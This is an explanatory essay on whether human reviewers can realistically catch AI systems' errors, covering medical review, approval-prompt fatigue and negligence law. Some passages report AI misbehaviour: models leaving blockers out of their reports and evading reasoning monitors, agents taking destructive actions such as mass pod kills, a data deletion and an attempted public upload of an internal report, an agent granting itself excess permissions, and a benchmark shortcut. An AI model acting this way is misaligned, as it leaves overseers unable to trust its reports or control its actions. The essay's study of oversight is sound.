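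Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's real ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-4's own mistakes. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

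When GPT-4 offered a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in roughly 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. They did so in about 30% of cases when the wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 offered a ranked list and the first diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it in 63% to 80% of cases. A company could therefore describe radiologists as good or bad at resisting GPT-4's errors by choosing which format's results to quote.

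That contrast deserves some caution. GPT-4's single diagnosis was wrong in only five of the 20 cases, its step-by-step answer in four, and the first diagnosis on its list in seven, so the groups did not always face the same errors. Some radiologists who gave the model's wrong answer might have reached it without the model, and rejecting that answer did not necessarily mean finding the right one. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models.

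Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but it suggests that people who can overrule a system do not reliably know when to do so. A reviewer who catches more errors only by rejecting more outputs has not become better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

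People also miss errors in advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that would not expect a doctor to catch every mistake in a colleague's opinion has little reason to expect a doctor to catch every mistake an AI system makes.

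### Checking what the system has written

Much of the review that doctors now do consists of correcting and signing letters or notes drafted by AI. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary-care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors the researchers had planted. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unchanged.

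*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This is some evidence that doctors don't simply send what the AI writes. However, the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, so some of the editing may have been shortening, which can leave an error such as a wrong dose in place.

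Human review of drafts sometimes works very well. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A reviewer can see a garbled drug name on the page, but will notice a missing allergy only by remembering it or going back to the source.

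Simulations differ from real review in ways that limit what they show about the defence that the human should have caught the error. Participants may be careless because they know that no patient will come to harm, or more careful than usual because they often know they are being studied. They usually don't know the patient, so they lack the background that might make an error look odd. On the other hand, few simulations include the interruptions of a full working day. These differences could bias the results in either direction, so the experiments don't necessarily understate how well real reviewers do.

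Surveys avoid the artificial setting but rely on self-reports. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). Of 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for referral letters and discharge summaries. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

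Those answers probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch. People may exaggerate how carefully they work, and they can only report the errors they noticed. They can also check a document and miss its errors. If a doctor checks 70% of outputs and finds half the errors in those, the doctor catches 35% of all errors. (The half is an invented figure, since the survey did not measure it.) Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading of the remaining 30%, which is that experienced users may read the risky passages closely and skim the rest.

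In the same survey, users who trusted the output more checked less of it. Users who had encountered a serious error checked about 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't establish whether the trust or the lighter checking came first. But if encountering errors keeps people careful, reviewers will become less careful as systems improve and make fewer errors.

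### Better results overall

The Swedish mammography trial is evidence against the view that human review of AI is hopeless. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious findings and sorted mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them.

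Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were slightly fewer of them with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. That difference could be chance, but the trial did establish its main point, that AI did not make this rate materially worse. Sánchez adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by about 44%.

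This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with a few dozen readers, because it involved real patients over a long period and the radiologists had good reason to take the work seriously. It supports the use of AI in hospital screening.

The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A programme can find more cancers overall even if radiologists become worse at finding the ones the AI misses. In Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid similarly did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for those without it, but they did far worse on the events that the aid failed to announce.

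People may also lose some of their ability to work without the system. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall. If the loss is real, a reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how long their employer has had them working with the system.

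### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The developer then releases a better version that makes only two errors per 1,000. The reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, becomes less alert and catches 40%.

| | First version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 40% |
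| Errors caught | 14 | 0.8 |
| Errors that slip through | 6 | 1.2 |
| Outputs reviewed for each error caught | about 71 | 1,250 |

The average number of errors that get through falls from 6 to 1.2. If all errors do equal harm, the better version is safer even if the reviewer stops catching anything, because two errors are still fewer than six. In practice, the remaining errors might be the strangest or most serious ones, which would reduce the benefit.

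Suppose one of the remaining errors injures somebody, and the company replies that the reviewer should have caught it. With the first version of the system, the company could at least say that this reviewer usually catches errors. With the better version, the reviewer misses most of them, so the company can still say that detection was possible but no longer that it was likely. This part of the defence may weaken as the system improves, and the company can't use the improvement in the total as evidence that the reviewer was a strong safeguard.

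The last row of the table helps to explain why. A reviewer of the first version finds an error about once every 71 outputs. With the better version, the reviewer finds one every 1,250 outputs, and it is hard to stay alert when almost all the outputs in between are correct.

An average catch rate doesn't show whether a reviewer could have caught a particular error. A rate of 40% might combine obvious mistakes that nearly everyone notices with subtle ones that almost nobody does. To argue that the reviewer could have caught the error, the company needs to know how often comparable reviewers catch that kind of error under similar conditions, including the time and information available. The higher that rate, the stronger the company's argument.

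### Whether accountability makes people check

One objection is that reviewers may miss errors because they don't expect to be blamed for them, and would look harder if they did. People often defend blame as an incentive for future reviewers, even if it is a little unfair to the one who missed the error.

In some experiments, accountability affected how many errors people made when using an automated aid. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but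 this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Dratsch has also recommended making users feel accountable for their decisions, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, similarly found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling less conscientious people that they are accountable would achieve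 little. The pilots may also have already felt so responsible that being held accountable made little difference.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published accountability experiments on people supervising automation, one by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 and one by Shah and Bliss. In earlier accountability research, the researcher had generally been present as an authority figure, and most experiments were too short to show how long the effects would last. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner, with no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify what they had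 done. Because the task involved sharing resources, the experiment provides little evidence about catching errors.

Telling people to check seems to be a poor substitute for holding them accountable. In a second experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some of them that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order to verify, nor the reminder, nor a second person significantly reduced errors. Explaining automation bias to students helped somewhat. Those who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the normal training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

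Some companies rely on terms of use that make users responsible for reviewing every output. Such a clause does roughly what the experimenters did when they told students they must verify, so there is little reason to think it raises the catch rate by itself.

Wilkins cites a review of the wider research on accountability, which found that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to account for themselves to an unknown audience. Blaming a reviewer after an accident comes too late to affect the reviewer's decision, but it can influence later reviewers if they hear about it and can do something differently.

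Suppose, generously, that accountability raises the catch rate for the better system in the worked example from 40% to 60%. The errors the reviewer misses fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 outputs, which may be worth having. But the developer's improvement, from 20 errors per 1,000 outputs to two, had already reduced missed errors by 4.8 per 1,000, even though the reviewer became less alert. If the purpose of blame is to prevent harm, the developer's incentives matter at least as much as the reviewer's.

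## How system design makes review difficult

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on screens, queues and rules that other people choose. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available ways of intervening work. A reviewer can improve only some of these conditions by trying harder. The developer largely decides what an agent shows and how a person can stop it, and the deployer decides how many items each reviewer gets and what happens to a reviewer who objects.

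Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, concludes that oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. The developers they observed mostly emphasised intervention, which is little help to people who can't tell when to intervene. They did so because adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

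### Too little time for each item

Suppose an office asks one caseworker to approve 300 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking all 300 would take 25 hours, or slightly more than three caseworkers' full days. A caseworker who insisted on proper checks would have 204 proposals left at the end of the day.

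The caseworker could have spent five minutes on the one proposal that went wrong, as the company can point out, but nobody knew which one it was until afterwards, and there wasn't time to check them all properly. A heavy queue therefore mainly weakens the premise that a reasonable person would have caught the error, since even a careful person with 96 seconds per proposal will miss some errors that take five minutes to find.

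The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known example of very fast review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that the company would cover for it. When they didn't match, Cigna's doctors signed off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours.

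Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

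PxDx was much simpler than an AI agent, but the speed of the review matters in the same way. A 1.2-second signature is very weak evidence that anyone checked the claim, and it is doubtful that checking was really the doctors' task. On ProPublica's account, the company set up a process in which doctors could deny claims in bulk, but the doctors still share some of the blame, for much the same reason as Carla, the caseworker who signed proposals she knew she couldn't check.

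### Evidence that comes only from the agent

More time helps a reviewer only if there is something to check the agent's work against. Ben, the caseworker whose file contained only the agent's summary, could have spent an hour on the file and still approved the wrong eviction, because the summary repeated the agent's mistake.

An agent's report can also leave out things the agent encountered. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The new models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, and OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.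 Two tests don't establish how often this happens in ordinary work. But a reviewer can't detect such an omission from the report alone, because a report that omits a missing file looks like a report of a task where every file was there.

A reviewer could read the record of the agent's actions instead of its summary, but such records can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system in which five specialised agents work together. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Most people could work out the answer themselves in less time.

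A reviewer who checks only the answer can miss a faulty method. In the biology lab, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent initially passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers.

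This is a good argument for auditing an agent's work afterwards, and it shows what an audit requires. The lab's researchers knew the correct method and had set aside time to look for departures from it. They were also testing the agent, so nobody had yet relied on the result. A reviewer with a queue of finished analyses is much less likely to find the same shortcut, and if someone has already acted on an analysis, finding it may not undo the harm.

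Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this either. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A reviewer without independent evidence often could not have detected the error. The remedy can be as simple as adding the dates of birth missing from Ben's file, provided they come from the office's own records and not from the agent.

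### Approval prompts that become routine

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Most of these requests are harmless, so a user who approves them all is nearly always right and may eventually stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic compares it with users' responses to the plans the agent submits for approval, 39% of which they reject. This suggests that people are willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. However, users might reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous, so the two rates don't directly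 measure attention.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

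The company also tested the same commands on the separate model that reviews actions in what it calls auto mode. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human testers caught six of the 116 it let through. So a human backing up this model, and clicking through prompts in the same way, would have caught about one in 20 of its misses.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. A developer looking at a command that could delete their own company's data might be more careful. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Even so, the human catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for the prompts to look like a strong safeguard.

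Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise that its agent asks before acting, even though a large share of its users never see the prompts.

Routine prompts mainly weaken the premise that a reasonable person would have caught the error. The testers were responsible for deciding, the dangerous command was on the screen, and refusing would have been easy, yet about six in seven approved it. A company that knows this about its own prompts has weak grounds for treating a click on "approve" as proof that the user considered the risk.

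Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because examining one important change is a different task from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. But the advice works only if the important change stands out from the other prompts.

### Actions too fast or too final to stop

A person watching an agent work can stop it only if the harm develops slowly enough, and the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, was too fast. Two near-misses at Anthropic show how destructive or irreversible actions can arise during ordinary work. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (a pod is a small group of programs that run together on a server) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In another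 session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewing model blocked the actions in both sessions before they took effect. Review afterwards would have been too late, because although a team can restart a training job at some expense, it can't be sure that nobody copied a report while it was public.

Even when an agent works slowly, live monitoring is harder than reading a finished log, because the reviewer has to interpret the same sort of information while the agent is changing its plan. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues that matter for the task. The lead researcher in the biology lab had a good cue for checking an agent that had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so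 the researcher plotted the positions of two legs and knew that something had already gone wrong if one line didn't rise as the other fell.

The researcher also described an error that this plot would not expose. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the lines still alternate, so even an expert who was watching the right plot at the right time could easily miss the shift.

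When an agent's action is fast and irreversible, a reviewer who could have recognised the harm may still have been unable to stop it. Developers and deployers can change this directly, for example by delaying deletions for a day, so that the reviewer has a day to intervene instead of nine seconds. Railway's usual delay on deletions might have given PocketOS time to intervene, but it did not apply.

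### Permissions wider than the task

An agent with broad permissions gives its reviewer more to check. If the agent can only read billing records, the reviewer can concentrate on whether it reads them correctly. If it can also create users and delete servers, any of its actions might do serious harm, including those unrelated to billing.

Agents sometimes widen permissions themselves. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. The reviewing model detected the mismatch. A person might have noticed it too, but only if they knew what the role allowed, which the names of cloud roles don't always make clear. In the Kiro outage, however, the engineer's role was too broad before anyone gave the agent its task.

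Excess permissions are mainly a reason to doubt that a reviewer's failure excuses everyone else. The reviewer may have missed a bad command, but whoever granted the permissions made it possible for that command to do so much damage. Sometimes the reviewer also granted the permissions, as when a developer working alone gives an agent a password that unlocks everything. In a large organisation, an administrator or a security team more often grants them.

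Setting permissions is part of what Passi and Singh call steering, or shaping an agent's work before it starts. Steering also includes giving the agent instructions, and the biology lab found drawbacks to both brief and detailed ones. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one. The team also worried that a very detailed prompt would contain so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's own ability.

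Ordinary users face a similar choice. If they give the agent short instructions, it has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Writing longer instructions means anticipating the mistakes and spelling out the method, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. It is therefore unfair to assume that a user could have prevented any given error with a better prompt.

Limiting permissions takes maintenance but doesn't require the same foresight. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of a system, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. This configuration work is still a better use of a person's attention than looking for one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

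### Reviewers who can't say no

A reviewer may find an error and still be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Employers sometimes penalize reviewers for departing from a system's output. In November 2023 the health-news site STAT reported on NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. NaviHealth set its employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed it risked discipline. The company said that the prediction was only a guide and that it did not use the algorithm to decide coverage. Employees were formally able to disagree with the prediction, but if one of them had followed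 a bad prediction and a patient had gone home too early, it would have been strange for the company to say that the employee should have overruled it.

Much milder penalties can also affect decisions. If the caseworker with 300 proposals can approve one with a click but has to fill in a ten-minute form to reject one, each rejection uses up the time allotted to about six other proposals. To avoid falling behind, the caseworker will probably reject only the most obvious mistakes, even though no manager has forbidden other rejections.

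Other workers come in only after the decision. In a 2026 study, Lee, Mutlu and Lee interviewed 16 workers, some of whom had to explain decisions that the AI had made. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but the arrangement is easy to mistake for supervision, because a person who gives a customer the reasons for a refusal looks like the person who refused. If that worker had no power to change the decision, the defence that "the human should have caught it" fails, because the worker's job was to explain the decision, not to check it.

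### What reviewers can do about it

Reviewers can still slow down, ask someone more senior, or refuse to approve what they can't check. When they do, managers learn that the process isn't working. If the caseworker checks 96 proposals properly and leaves 204 in the queue, managers can no longer pretend that one person is enough. Approving all 300 without proper checks would hide the problem until somebody is harmed.

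Reviewers can also decide where to spend their time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams. The caseworker might similarly spend five minutes on each of the 60 proposals that could lead to someone losing their home, which would take five hours and leave 45 seconds for each of the other 240. This is a sensible compromise if the proposals arrive with enough information to sort them, which again depends on the developer and the deployer.

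A reviewer who could have slowed down or asked for help and did neither has a weaker excuse. But slowing down works only where the employer tolerates a backlog, and asking for help works only if someone answers. If a reviewer reports that the queue is too long and a manager does nothing, the report is evidence that the organisation knew about the problem.

Developers also have a fair point that friction slows work down. Anthropic found that, among its business customers, people using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though some of that difference may come from who chose to use it. Slow review can also affect people outside the business. When an agent proposes to start a tenant's housing payments, the tenant has to wait for the review.

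Too many permission prompts can also weaken review. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. People would probably consider prompts more carefully if they appeared only before actions that could do lasting damage. Passi and Singh similarly argue for deliberate points at which a person can inspect or halt the work without having to watch all of it. An agent's developer and deployer mostly decide whether it has such points.

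### Was the review feasible?

Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on medical AI by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. If independent evidence is added to the list, these conditions can be used to test a particular review after something has gone wrong.

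1. **Time.** Multiply the number of items by the minutes that a proper check takes. Did the reviewer have that many minutes, or a sound way of choosing which items to check fully?
2. **Evidence.** Did the reviewer have information, apart from the agent's own account, that would have exposed this error?
3. **Knowledge.** Did the reviewer know enough about the task and the system to recognise the error from that information?
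4. **Intervention.** Could the reviewer still have prevented or reversed the action at that point?
5. **Authority.** Would a refusal have stopped the action, and could the reviewer have refused without being punished for it?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the company can't fairly say the reviewer should have caught the error, though the reviewer may deserve criticism for something else, such as signing without looking. Ben's review fails the test on the evidence question, while Ana's passes because she had the full file.

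A company's own description of the job is a less certain guide to what its reviewers can catch. A manual may allow five minutes per item when the queue allows 96 seconds. Deployers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by occasionally putting known errors into the queue, with safeguards so that they do no harm. Anthropic's vendor did this with a single altered prompt per tester. A deployer that has never tried it has little basis for claiming that its reviewers would normally catch such an error.

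## What reasonable care requires of a reviewer

A reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority to catch an error may still miss it. The defence then depends on its third premise, that a reasonable person in the same position would have caught it. Courts apply much the same standard in cases of negligence, the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

Suppose an outside accountant approves supplier payments that an AI agent prepares for a client, and one payment goes to a fraudster's bank account. To win a negligence claim against the accountant, the client has to prove the four elements that Lawfare, a legal publication, lists for American law, and has to show that each is more likely true than not:

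1. **Duty.** The accountant owed the client reasonable care. The contract between them usually makes this easy to prove.
2. **Breach.** The accountant took less care than a reasonable accountant would have taken.
3. **Causation.** Proper care would have prevented the loss, and the loss was of the kind that made care necessary.
4. **Damage.** The client lost money.

A careful accountant can miss a wrong account number, so even if the error is obvious to anyone who looks at the payment now, that doesn't prove breach. It doesn't prove causation either, because an accountant who had nothing to compare the number with wouldn't have caught the error even with the most careful check.

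### Judging a check after the harm

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on judgments of negligence. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

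The severity of the harm can also affect professionals' judgments. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

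Neither experiment involved AI, but this bias seems especially likely to hurt a person who missed an AI system's error. The accountant saw the bad payment among hundreds of good ones, while a judge sees it alone and already knows what is wrong with it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that hindsight is a bigger problem in AI cases because experts often can't reconstruct why the system failed. After a mechanical accident, they can find the sheared bolt and ask who should have noticed it. Without such an explanation, a court may treat the accident itself as proof that somebody was careless.

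### Weighing the cost of the check

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide how much care is reasonable in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. People must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose one in every thousand payments the agent prepares would go to the wrong account, and each such error would cost the client $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per payment. If checking a payment takes $10 of the accountant's time, it seems the accountant should check it.

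This assumes that the check works. If the check has only some chance, d, of exposing the error, its cost should be compared with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L × d

Comparing the account number with the supplier's signed contract might expose 90% of wrong numbers. That check is worth $45, so an accountant who skips it to save $10 is negligent. Rereading the agent's summary might expose only 10%, so it is worth $5 and skipping it is not negligent. At these prices, a check has to catch at least one error in five to be worth making. An accountant who has the contract can't use the weakness of the summary as an excuse for missing an error, because a better check was available.

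Under the formula, if only one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the expected loss per payment is $5, so even a perfect check isn't worth $10. A reasonable accountant might then check only a sample of payments, or only the largest. A company that advertises an error rate this low can't easily call customers careless for not checking everything.

Real cases are seldom this simple. Nobody may have measured P or d, and a lost home is hard to price. Juries usually hear about a reasonable person, not a formula, and some legal scholars reject the economic approach entirely. But the calculation does separate two questions that are combined in the phrase "should have caught it": whether the reviewer should have made a check, and whether that check would have found the error.

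The d in the formula is the chance that a proper check catches an error, which may be much higher than the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, but most people who read it attentively would probably have seen the danger. A reviewer can be careless even if most other reviewers would have made the same mistake. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

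That seems too harsh when the failure comes from a limit on human attention. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, describes two ways a court could treat someone who stops paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It could demand extraordinary alertness of anyone who uses the machine, or accept that a reasonable person need not do what psychologists have found the average person can't. The formula suggests a compromise. Reading one prompt carefully takes a few seconds, but staying equally careful through 60 prompts takes much more effort, and that effort is part of B.

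### When the system perceives what people cannot

Htin argues that for some systems the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours from patterns that no human can see, a doctor can't verify its output by looking at the same scan. Htin notes that some people conclude that a doctor who fails to verify the output is not negligent.

This is persuasive if the only possible check is to repeat what the machine did. But looking at the scan is cheap. The trouble is that looking is useless, so it is d that approaches zero, while B stays small. The difference matters because a different check may work. A doctor who can't see the pattern may be able to order a biopsy or scan the patient again in three months. These checks can be expensive, painful or slow, but their burden is finite, and a court can weigh it against the risk. (What the medical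 standard of care requires of doctors is a separate matter.)

Htin's argument also covers only some errors. Most of the cancers that the AI missed in the British breast-screening study were visible to readers working alone. A person with the right document can recognise that an agent has confused two tenants or paid the wrong account. Htin is right that more vigilance can't help when a system perceives more than any human and no other test exists. Htin would respond by placing new duties on developers and deployers.

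### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by dividing AI systems into two types. Some are designed to replicate a human ability, such as recognising a bus on the road. People can oversee these because they can do the task themselves. Others are designed to exceed human ability, such as by predicting which treatment will suit a particular patient. Their users often have no principled basis for judging an output wrong, and may discover the error only after it causes harm.

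Selbst argues that for the second type, the law can judge whether it was reasonable to use the system at all. If it was, blaming the user for errors that no human could detect amounts to strict liability, or liability without fault. Selbst expects courts to avoid that result, so people injured by AI will often lose their negligence claims, even if AI makes accidents rarer overall.

The argument has an important exception for obvious errors. Selbst imagines a person steering a drone on instructions from an AI system that, because of faulty training, directs them out of the permitted area. Somebody who obeys an instruction that makes no sense is still to blame. Better explanations can also make hidden errors obvious. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, probably because they had received faster treatment. A doctor who could see that link might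 be negligent for following it. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, a doctor who saw the link would still not have known whether it was right.

Today's agents don't fit this division well. People can check much of their work, such as text, code and transactions, which makes Selbst's worry about detection less serious. But Selbst also assumed that each system had a single purpose, so its failures would be of an expected kind, such as wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic tool. A coding agent can do something far outside its task, as the one at PocketOS did, and the more things an agent can do, the harder it is for a reviewer to know where to look.

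Later writers disagree about how much the law has to change. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, suggests in *AI Tort Liability* that existing negligence principles may be enough. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks agents create a real difficulty, because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have foreseen it. Yao would apply the ordinary rules for defective products and warnings to an agent used purely as a tool, and different rules when a person and an agent plan together or the agent deviates on its own.

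*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers should not escape liability just because a harm came about in a new or obscure way. A company might try to use this argument against the reviewer, who also knows that agents make mistakes, but that general knowledge supports different conclusions about developers and reviewers. A developer who knows that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files can restrict deletion for everyone, while a reviewer who knows this has a reason to check but still doesn't know which of 300 proposals is wrong.

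### Lawyers who cite invented cases

The defence is strongest against lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI system made up. In 2023, Manhattan federal judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief full of cases ChatGPT invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that lets a lawyer look up a cited case, if it exists. This check is quick, relies on court records rather than the AI system, and exposes nearly every invented case.

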